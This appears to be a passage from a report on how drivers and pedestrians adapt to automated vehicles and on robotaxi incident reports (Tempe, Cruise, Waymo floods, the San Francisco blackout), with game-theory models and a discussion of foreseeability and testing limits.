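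A change in the mix of traffic can also be mistaken for adaptation by drivers. In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), raising the share of automated trucks cut the time that drivers spent at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1% of their following time. This happened because drivers were behind a truck more often and kept longer gaps behind trucks, not because they had changed how they followed. Studies of light trucks on real roads have found that drivers keep shorter gaps behind them, so the direction of this effect needs checking in real traffic.

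For today's robotaxis, which drive singly and keep generous distances, copying might even make other drivers more careful. None of these experiments tested that.

### Following a single automated car

Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues ran a field test in 2019 with nine American drivers. Each drove last in a line of three vehicles, behind either an automated car or a human-driven one. According to Razmi Rad and colleagues, the drivers felt more comfortable behind the automated car and followed it more closely. But the automated car may have driven more smoothly, and the drivers may have been responding to that.

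Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested ten drivers in China in 2020. According to Soni, Reddy and colleagues' *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), drivers who trusted the technology kept short headways behind the automated car, sceptics kept long ones, and neutral drivers did not distinguish it from other cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) presents the cause as disputed, with the Chinese team attributing drivers' reactions to trust rather than to how the car drives. Ten drivers in three groups are too few to settle the dispute. If the finding holds, the average headway in a city could stay the same while most drivers changed theirs, some following more closely and others further back.

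Soni and colleagues removed the difference in driving style by using the same Toyota Prius and professional driver throughout. To make the Prius look automated, they put a fake lidar on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the wheel low, where his hands were hard to see. Eighteen men took part, each in his own car, on a quiet 3 km road in the Netherlands. There was no significant difference in the headway they kept behind the Prius when it looked automated and when it didn't. Half kept longer headways behind the "automated" car and half kept shorter ones, which is consistent with the Chinese result but also with chance. The GPS sensors were accurate only to 4 metres, about 0.27 seconds at the speeds driven, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

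Much less evidence exists on how drivers misread the braking of automated vehicles. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) uses recorded traffic to compare drivers' accelerations with those of the vehicle directly ahead. It suggests that people may anticipate a human-driven vehicle ahead of them more easily than an automated one, especially near traffic lights and crosswalks. The recordings contained few automated vehicles, and accelerations alone can't show what a driver expected. A direct test would have to compare braking times behind marked and unmarked vehicles that stop in the same unexpected way.

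### Pulling out and cutting in

The men in the Dutch test did behave differently when the Prius was behind them or approaching. At the start of each run, a participant waited in a parking area while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants indicated significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated.

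Before their last three encounters with the "automated" car, participants also read a short text about it. One group read that it drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately. Their average gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, a drop of about 14 metres at that speed. The other group read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average changed little, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. These results are tentative because the groups had only nine and eight members and already differed by two seconds before reading anything. Participants also responded only with a hand gesture, and some of the men might have been less bold if they had really had to pull out.

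The drivers did actually overtake, however, and moved back into the lane an average of 1.7 seconds ahead of the "automated" car, or 1.3 seconds if they had read the favourable text. Among those who had slowed down to follow the car before overtaking, this gap shrank with repeated encounters, which is the closest these experiments came to recording people learning.

Soni and colleagues note that in both situations the participant expected the other car to keep a safe distance, whereas when following he had to keep it himself. That pattern fits trust or exploitation and is hard to explain by copying. Trust and exploitation are harder to separate, but on average the men gave the car almost the same trust ratings in both guises, which counts against trust as the whole explanation. Soni and colleagues also describe a German simulator study by Trende and colleagues (2019), in which 17 drivers under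 time pressure accepted gaps at an intersection more often when the approaching car was automated. The time pressure makes exploitation somewhat more plausible in that study.

Not every experiment found this effect. In another simulation study that Soni and colleagues cite, clearly marking automated vehicles made no difference to how people drove. Some people evidently become more hesitant around automated vehicles rather than bolder. In two Korean experiments with 30 drivers each, lane changes near platoons took longer, which the researchers attributed to psychological burden.

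All these participants knew they were in an experiment. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) instead used recordings from Waymo's vehicles in ordinary traffic. The 25,906 scenarios included 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo vehicle and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo vehicle and 9.57 metres in front of the others.

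| Gap at the moment of cutting in | In front of the Waymo vehicle | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Drivers cut in closer to the Waymo vehicle than to other vehicles on average, but were less likely to cut in extremely close. The overall difference is modest, since in a random pair of cut-ins, one in front of the Waymo vehicle and one in front of another vehicle, the Waymo vehicle's gap would be smaller about 57% of the time. The difference persisted when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only events at similar speeds, with median gaps of 7.51 metres for the Waymo vehicle and 9.25 metres for other vehicles.

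Their interpretation is weaker than their measurement. They treat a larger speed difference in front of the Waymo vehicle as a sign that drivers were exploiting it. But by their own definition, a positive difference means that the driver cutting in was going faster than the vehicle behind, so the gap was opening. That makes the manoeuvre safer, and people cut in that way in front of human drivers too. They also say that Soni and colleagues found shorter following headways, but the Dutch test did not show this. As they acknowledge, an automated vehicle that keeps a long distance from the car ahead may create the space that people move into. A courteous human driver might attract the same cut-ins, and the recordings do not show whether the other drivers had noticed that the vehicle was automated.

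Some passengers believe that other drivers behave differently around robotaxis. One passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that the robotaxi doesn't dare to compete for lanes while "other cars dare to cut in front of it". But passengers can't tell why a driver cut in, and they have no matched set of human-driven taxis for comparison.

### A game between a pedestrian and a car

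Pedestrians have more to lose from a collision than drivers do, and on most streets they give way even where the law gives them priority. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) predicts that automated vehicles will reverse this. It summarises his article in the *Journal of Planning Education and Research*, which models the encounter between pedestrian and vehicle as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

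An economics blog post, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), gives illustrative payoffs for a game of this kind. Each cell of the table shows the pedestrian's payoff and then the car's.

| | Car goes | Car stays |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian stays | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If the car goes, the pedestrian does better to stay, because a payoff of 1 is better than −5. If she stays, the car does better to go, because 3 is better than 0. "Car goes, pedestrian stays" is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is "pedestrian goes, car stays". In a third equilibrium both choose at random, with the car going one time in three and the pedestrian three times in seven. Road rules and local custom, not the payoffs, determine which equilibrium occurs. UC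 Santa Cruz's *Driving change* notes that pedestrians in Manhattan often claim a priority that pedestrians elsewhere give up.

Programming the car always to yield removes the "car goes" column from the payoff table. The pedestrian then gets 3 for crossing and 0 for waiting, and so crosses every time. The car gets 1 and can no longer get 3.

A small extension shows how certain she has to be. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the car will go, and let L be her loss in a collision. Crossing is worth −Lq + 3(1 − q) to her on average, and staying is worth q, so she should cross if

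q < 3 / (L + 4)

With L = 5, the pedestrian should cross whenever the chance that the car won't stop is below one in three, which is far too bold. With a more realistic L of 1,000, the limit is about 0.3%. Few pedestrians are that sure that a human driver will stop, since the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. They could be that sure about an automated car after watching a few hundred automated cars stop.

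The formula also shows why the prediction depends on whether pedestrians can recognise automated cars, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* mentions in its account of the article. Suppose one human driver in ten would fail to stop, automated cars always stop, and the pedestrian can't tell them apart. With L = 1,000, she should start crossing at will only when about 97% of the cars are automated. If she can easily recognise the automated cars, she can cross in front of them at will, however few there are.

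Millard-Ball adds that the car must have enough distance to brake. It must also detect the pedestrian. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses a similar game between a family and an automated vehicle, and observes that crossing becomes less appealing if the vehicle might not stop, for example because its sensors missed someone. A pedestrian who has seen a hundred cars yield cannot know about such a rare failure. If people learn to step out, they will expose themselves more often to any remaining detection failures, and a miss rate that was tolerable when pedestrians waited at the kerb may no longer be.

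### Do pedestrians behave as the game predicts?

Pedestrians' stated willingness to cross in front of automated vehicles differs from their observed behaviour. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 respondents were more willing to cross in a risky situation in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human-driven one. It also summarises a French experiment by Dommes and colleagues (2021), in which 60 people crossed a street in virtual reality. They hesitated in front of automated vehicles, starting later and taking longer to cross.

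In the French experiment, participants tended to accept shorter gaps when an automated vehicle gave way in the near lane while a conventional one was approaching in the far lane. This is more worrying than the experiment's average result, because the first vehicle's yielding may have led them into the path of the second. A manufacturer that tested only its own vehicle's encounter with the pedestrian would record a successful yield and miss this risk.

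Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a real vehicle that did not always give way (this is a different Soni from the Dutch test). As the vehicle and the pedestrian approached each other, the vehicle repeatedly chose between full and half speed at random, with probabilities taken from the equilibrium of a step-by-step version of the game of chicken. It became more likely to yield as they got closer, but was never certain to, so the pedestrian couldn't rely on it yielding. This was meant to solve the "freezing robot problem", in which a machine that always stops makes no progress through a crowd.

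Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to walk in tiny steps to match. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. This figure is a poor measure of their boldness, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which pushes the result towards an even split. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty about the vehicle yielding kept people from going first.

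The fitted model implies that participants would have accepted a "collision" to save three seconds. Soni and Fox suspect that participants were confident the safety operator would stop the vehicle, or that the penalty they cared about was an uncomfortably close pass. Three emergency stops support the first explanation. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without him. This is Millard-Ball's mechanism on a small scale, since they stepped in front of the vehicle once they believed that something would always stop it.

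There is less evidence from real streets. Another passenger interviewed about robotaxis recalled one that kept letting others go and stood still for more than 30 minutes. This sounds like a freezing robot, although the vehicle may have been stuck for another reason. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites studies of robots in public places where bystanders cleared a path for the robot and adapted to its movements rather than bullying it. Findings about delivery robots on pavements may not apply to cars, however.

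A proper test would count how often people step out in front of recognisable robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings, and repeat the count as the fleet grows. None of these studies did this. So far, the prediction has support from theory, stated intentions and three participants who behaved mischievously, but the best controlled comparison of actual crossings found that pedestrians hesitated. They may have hesitated because they hadn't yet learned what the vehicles do. According to The Register (2016), Millard-Ball expects pedestrians who don't already know that the cars will yield to learn this from encountering them.

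### When the vehicle adapts too

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles keep at least 2 metres of extra distance where cut-ins are likely. They also suspect that long gaps attract cut-ins. If so, the extra distance will attract more of them, and the next set of recordings will seem to justify an even larger gap. A shorter gap would discourage some drivers from cutting in, but leave less room for error when others do. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) reports a similar effect behind the vehicle. In its preliminary results, the human driver followed an "altruistic" automated vehicle much more closely than an "egoistic" one.

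This loop is more dangerous in the pedestrian game. By the formula above, a car that went ahead slightly more than 0.3% of the time would deter a pedestrian with L = 1,000, provided that she knew about it. After months of watching the old software yield, she doesn't know that the new software sometimes goes ahead. Until pedestrians learn this, anyone crossing when it does will be sure that the car will stop. The weeks after such an update could therefore be more dangerous than either the period before it or the eventual equilibrium. Soni and Fox hope that the discomfort of a close pass can replace the threat of a collision, which would let pedestrians learn with less harm, but an experiment at 0.2 metres per second can't show that this works at 30 miles per hour.

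This loop also undermines simulation. A traffic simulator needs rules for how its human drivers behave, and engineers usually fit these to recordings of people reacting to other people. Suppose an engineer takes her cut-ins from the right-hand column of the table above. Out of 1,000 simulated cut-ins, 374 will have gaps of 5 to 10 metres and 144 will have gaps under 5 metres. For the Waymo vehicles in the recordings, the figures were 589 and 91. Her simulator would be too easy between 5 and 10 metres and too hard below 5 metres, so she couldn't correct it with a simple safety margin.

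Assumptions about driver behaviour affect traffic flow research as well as safety tests. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, observe that studies with different assumptions have reached different conclusions about how stable mixed traffic is and how many vehicles a road can carry. Some researchers have begun to include adaptation, as Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) do for T-junctions in *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency*. This is an improvement, but a one-off correction still assumes stationarity, because it treats the new behaviour as fixed. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), surprisingly few methods represent people and automated vehicles adapting to each other.

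An engineer could instead let simulated drivers learn, rewarding them for saving time and penalising them for collisions. The simulated drivers might then discover ways of exploiting the vehicle before real drivers did. This method could show that a vehicle is exploitable, but not how many people would exploit it, because how often the simulated drivers do so depends on how the engineer weighs time against danger.

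### Measuring a lasting change

Simulators are good for finding causes because researchers can change one feature of the traffic at a time and let people make mistakes that would be dangerous on a road. But participants typically drive for about an hour and can't get hurt, and a driver who copies a platoon's driving for ten minutes may stop noticing platoons after a month of commuting beside them. Short field trials use real moving vehicles, but they mostly capture people's expectations, since someone who meets a "self-driving" car for the first time is acting on what he has heard about it.

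Traffic recordings show people who aren't taking part in an experiment, but the Waymo scenarios last only 9.1 seconds each, so a researcher can't tell how many robotaxis a driver has met before. Repeating the measurement on the same streets every year would show whether the typical gap is shrinking. The vehicle's software would also have changed, so the researcher would have to separate its effect from that of drivers' growing experience.

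Crash records cover years and measure the outcome that matters most. But it is hard to tell from them whether people have adapted to automated vehicles, because a crash report seldom shows whether the other driver recognised the vehicle as automated or had come to expect it to yield. Rear-end collisions could increase because people were following more closely or because an update had made the vehicle brake more often. Either change could go unnoticed if the overall crash rate were falling.

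Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. In the experiments described here, each person was observed for at most a few drives or a few dozen crossings. Soni and colleagues call for longer studies because adaptation develops over repeated encounters. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* finds that no large-scale data track such encounters as automated vehicles become more common.

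A suitable study would equip several hundred drivers with recorders before robotaxis arrived in their city, track them for a year or two, and compare them with similar drivers in a city without robotaxis. It would also log which software version each robotaxi was running when a driver encountered it. Its first results would still come only after the vehicles had been on the road for some time, too late to inform the decision to release them.

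## What incident reports show about unforeseen objects and conditions

Incident reports also come too late to inform a release, but they record what real vehicles did in situations they were not prepared for. Seven well-documented cases from the United States between 2018 and 2026 involve a pedestrian, a bus, a towed truck, a person under a car, chains across driveways, floodwater and a power cut. Several led to a recall, in which the manufacturer formally declares a safety defect and corrects it. For an ADS, the correction is usually a software update or a limit on where the vehicle may drive.

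### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo with a safety driver, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in the last six seconds before the crash.

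| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

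Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of the woman moving sideways across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from motion observed while it kept the pedestrian label, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

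The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. They relied on the safety driver to intervene, but she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit the pedestrian.

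Within the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, so it could still have stopped if the prediction had been right. A test with a simulated pedestrian crossing at the same spot might not have revealed the fault, because a pedestrian without a bicycle might have kept the same label throughout. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

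### A bus and a truck in unusual positions

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, injuring nobody. The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car and then halted. According to the defect description quoted by InsideEVs, the car had at first perceived both sections of the bus. Autoblog (2023) explains that the rear section then hid the front one, but the software kept relying on the front section's expected movement even though the rear section had stopped.

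Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days. The recall letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2023) lists software versions dated 12 January and 9 February 2023. An update may therefore have introduced the error, although Cruise may have had no older versions left in service.

Waymo had a comparable failure in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle hit the pickup at low relative speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collision to the ADS, which may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The pickup's rearmost axle was turned, so it didn't follow in line behind the tow truck as a towed vehicle normally does. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the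 same pickup.

The two vehicles presumably ran the same software, so their collisions reveal only one type of hazard. Waymo updated the 444 affected systems by 12 January 2024. After the collisions, it called the configuration "exceptionally rare".

### Dragging a pedestrian after an impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle in the next lane. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, determined that the ADS had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the ADS could not have predicted the first collision and slowed only slightly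 before hitting her.

She then fell out of the lidar's view, and a wheel ran over her before the vehicle stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision. It was designed to pull over after such a collision, so the vehicle drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. According to Electrek (2024), the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

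Pulling over after a minor scrape clears the lane, but it is dangerous when somebody is underneath the vehicle. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) places the defect in the collision detection subsystem of 950 systems, and NHTSA describes the triggering situation as a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path. In this case, perception worked well until the impact and failed just afterwards. A test that ended at the collision, as a search for crashes naturally would, could not have revealed that failure.

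### Chains and gates

Waymo vehicles collided with gates, chains strung across driveways and similar barriers over a longer period. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation and cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo reported nine more to the agency, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt in any of the sixteen collisions.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the ADS detected or responded to the barrier, without giving the proportions. A thin chain probably returns few lidar points, so some of these cases may resemble the missed chairs and buckets in the experiments described earlier. However, Waymo states that its safety processes had already identified the problem and software updates were in progress when the investigation began. In November 2024, 23 months after the first collision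 on NHTSA's list, the company released the update named in the recall, and it finished installing it across the fleet in late December. The recall, filed in May 2025, covered 1,212 systems.

Under ISO's classification, these barriers had moved from Area 3 (unknown hazards) to Area 2 (known hazards) while the vehicles were still hitting them.

### Water that the vehicle had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The flood carried it into a creek. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems, states that on faster roads a vehicle with the defect may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

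A taxi should slow for a puddle, but one that stopped at every puddle would be impractical in the rain. The ADS had to determine whether the water was shallow enough to cross, and stop if it couldn't determine this. Testing whether it detects water would not have covered that decision.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The restrictions did not change what a vehicle would do once it reached deep water. Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy. On 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. No amended report with a final remedy seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

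The interim limits failed within weeks, when another empty Waymo vehicle got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta on 20 May. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that the street flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, and that Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on such alerts. By 25 May, the company had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

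When heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, several Waymo vehicles made the opposite mistake: they stopped at water and stayed there, according to local accounts collected in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). One blocked one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street, and other drivers went into deeper water to get around it. Elsewhere, a passenger said his vehicle had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. It is unclear whether new software explains the change in behavior, because the recall concerned faster roads.

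### One power cut and 829 vehicles

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its vehicles to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Sometimes, though, a vehicle requests confirmation that it may proceed and waits for an answer from a remote assistant, a person who can advise it from a distance. Waymo introduced this precaution early in its deployment and found that it worked in smaller outages.

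According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the vehicles had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some vehicles waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and over 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

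A calculation with invented staffing figures shows why the trouble could build so quickly. If each of the 829 vehicles needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about eight need it at once on average, and more than 20 do less than 0.02% of the time. Twenty assistants would therefore almost always be enough. But if a blackout causes a third of the vehicles to need help at the same moment, the 20 assistants face 276 requests. If each request takes 30 seconds, the last vehicle waits about seven minutes. By then the first vehicles may have reached another dark signal and requested help again.

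Testing one vehicle at a time can measure the 1% but not the chance that hundreds of vehicles will request assistance at the same time. In such a test, the assistant answers promptly, the vehicle proceeds, and the safeguard passes. Hundreds of simultaneous requests are a correlated failure, in which a common cause affects many vehicles at once. This can occur even when every vehicle behaves as designed.

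Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An outage that disables traffic lights can also make it harder to free stopped vehicles. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks too, and warns that hundreds of frozen vehicles could block the streets after an earthquake.

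*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another at the burning substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, most of it probably on hold.

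San Francisco and Wuhan, China, have both had mass stoppages. In Wuhan, more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to notify vehicles that a whole region has lost power. These changes should reduce requests in the next blackout, but whether they are enough depends on how many assistants are available. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance. Koopman wants companies to plan for surges in demand before a hurricane or earthquake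 causes one.

### What kind of gap each case reveals

| Case | Main gap | Evidence that the maker knew of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | known road user in a confusing configuration, then a delayed response | yes, from its own drivers |
| Articulated bus | known object in a new configuration | none published |
| Towed pickup | known object in a new configuration | none published |
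| Dragged pedestrian | wrong response after a misread impact | none published |
| Chains and gates | missed object or wrong response | yes, before the regulator asked |
| Floodwater | wrong response | yes, in general terms |
| Power cut | many vehicles needing help at once | yes, on a smaller scale |

No case involves an object that the engineers could never have heard of. The chains come closest to the unfamiliar objects used in laboratory tests, but they are ordinary too. Two later Waymo recalls also concern things every driver knows: school buses (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

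In most of the seven cases, the system detected what mattered but then mispredicted its movement or chose a poor action, so improving only the detection of strange objects would have prevented few of these incidents. Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, but they fit Wagner and colleagues' view that decisions in rare situations are the main obstacle better than they fit the benchmarks' emphasis on detection.

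### Were they foreseeable?

Pedestrians, floods and power cuts are familiar hazards, so a sceptic could argue that a careful company would have foreseen every case in the table. On this view, the incidents happened because the companies lacked diligence, and we can learn nothing from them about the limits of testing before release.

The hazard in the Tempe crash, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, was already known. The NTSB found that Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber's safety drivers had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre restaged the crash on a closed course, a standard model of the same car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Investigators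 named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor.

The sceptic also has a good case on the flood and, at least after the first few collisions, on the chains. Waymo's filing refers to "additional" restrictions, which implies that the company already had some for flooding. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that high water had caught another Waymo vehicle in the same city about two weeks earlier.

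Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge". San Francisco officials replied that everyone knows such disasters will happen, whatever the company calls them. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline during another emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

The objection is much weaker for the bus, the towed pickup and the dragging. Claims Journal (2023) reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", but that did not make the software's error predictable. An engineer could have listed "articulated bus pulls out and stops" as a scenario and run it from several angles without ever producing the moment when the rear section hid the front. To catch the error, she would have had to foresee a fault in the software as well as the event on the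 road.

Much of the disagreement over whether an incident was foreseeable comes from how each side chooses to describe it after the event, as it did with completeness. A critic describes the Phoenix incident as a collision with a truck, which anyone could have foreseen. Waymo describes a vehicle under tow with its rearmost axle turned, persistently at an angle and out of line, which sounds unique. Cruise (2023) called the bus collision an "anomalous occurrence".

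A fairer method would have each company deposit its list of hazards with an outside body before release, so that the wording could not change later. A year later, assessors would count the incidents that matched an entry closely enough that the vehicle would have failed a test written from it. They would attribute matched incidents to a lack of diligence and the rest to a lack of knowledge. None of the three companies appears to have published such a list.

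A diligent company can also prepare for events it hasn't foreseen by using cruder rules. A vehicle that stayed still after every impact until someone had checked around it would not have dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise's engineers would not have needed to imagine how she would get there. But the same rule would leave vehicles standing in traffic after every minor bump. Stopping for all water of unknown depth has a similar drawback, as drivers on Oak Street discovered. A company can therefore foresee a class of hazard and still not have a safe response to it.

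Under this objection, Tempe and most of the chain, flood and power-cut cases are not evidence that nobody could have written a complete scenario set. The objection does less to weaken the more modest claim that nobody can show at release that a set is complete enough. The residual risk at release includes hazards that a company knew about but underestimated, so an estimate that assumed perfect diligence would be too low. But Waymo didn't compare the collisions with a rate forecast before release in any of its three filings on the pickup, the barriers and the flood, so the filings don't show that a forecast failed.

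### What the reports leave out

Waymo's filings on the pickup, the barriers and the flood give no explanation in the field for the cause of the defect. The technical analysis of the Cruise dragging is 86 pages long, but Koopman (2024) had to study the incident using a redacted version. The reliability of the prior knowledge column in the table above therefore depends on what the companies chose to disclose.

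Companies can also fail to disclose information at the outset. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise repeats that allegation in its own statement. The chronology of Waymo's recall doesn't include the earlier San Antonio flooding incident.

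Even incident records made in good faith are a heavily selected sample. A vehicle that misses a chain by a few centimetres may never appear in a public record. San Francisco's agencies warn that they greatly undercounted their incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, while Waymo's 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark traffic signals. SFCTA's account of the hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops, not vehicles. Four of the seven cases involve Waymo, which may reflect the size of its fleet and how much paperwork it has filed.

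None of the reports includes the encounters that vehicles handled safely. Waymo's recall report, for example, does not give the total number of chains and gates that the company's vehicles encountered. The 16 collisions with these barriers would be a failure rate of 1.6% if the vehicles had encountered 1,000 of them, and 0.0016% if they had encountered a million.

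## Traffic rules that change after release

A change in the law can make an ADS's behaviour wrong even though the vehicle and the street stay the same. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers turning into a side road were supposed to give way to pedestrians who had started to cross it. On 29 January 2022, a revised code extended this to pedestrians waiting to cross. No driverless taxi service was running in Britain then, but an ADS that had passed every test of this turn under the old code could have failed some of them under the new one.

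The scenario set probably already included a pedestrian waiting at the corner of a side road. The new rule changed only the correct response, so the measures of completeness discussed earlier would have stayed the same, and a better scenario set would not have prevented the problem. Driving past the pedestrian may do no harm at first, but it becomes dangerous once people rely on the new rule and step into the road.

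### How a rule gets into the software

Automated vehicles store some traffic rules in their maps. Before a robotaxi service opens in a city, the company usually surveys the streets and records the lanes, speed limits, stop lines, banned turns and positions of traffic lights. If a council lowers a limit from 30 to 20 mph, the company edits one number and sends the new map to its fleet. This takes little work or testing because the driving software stays the same. But somebody has to notice the change, or the vehicle's cameras have to read the new sign and the software has to give the sign priority over the map.

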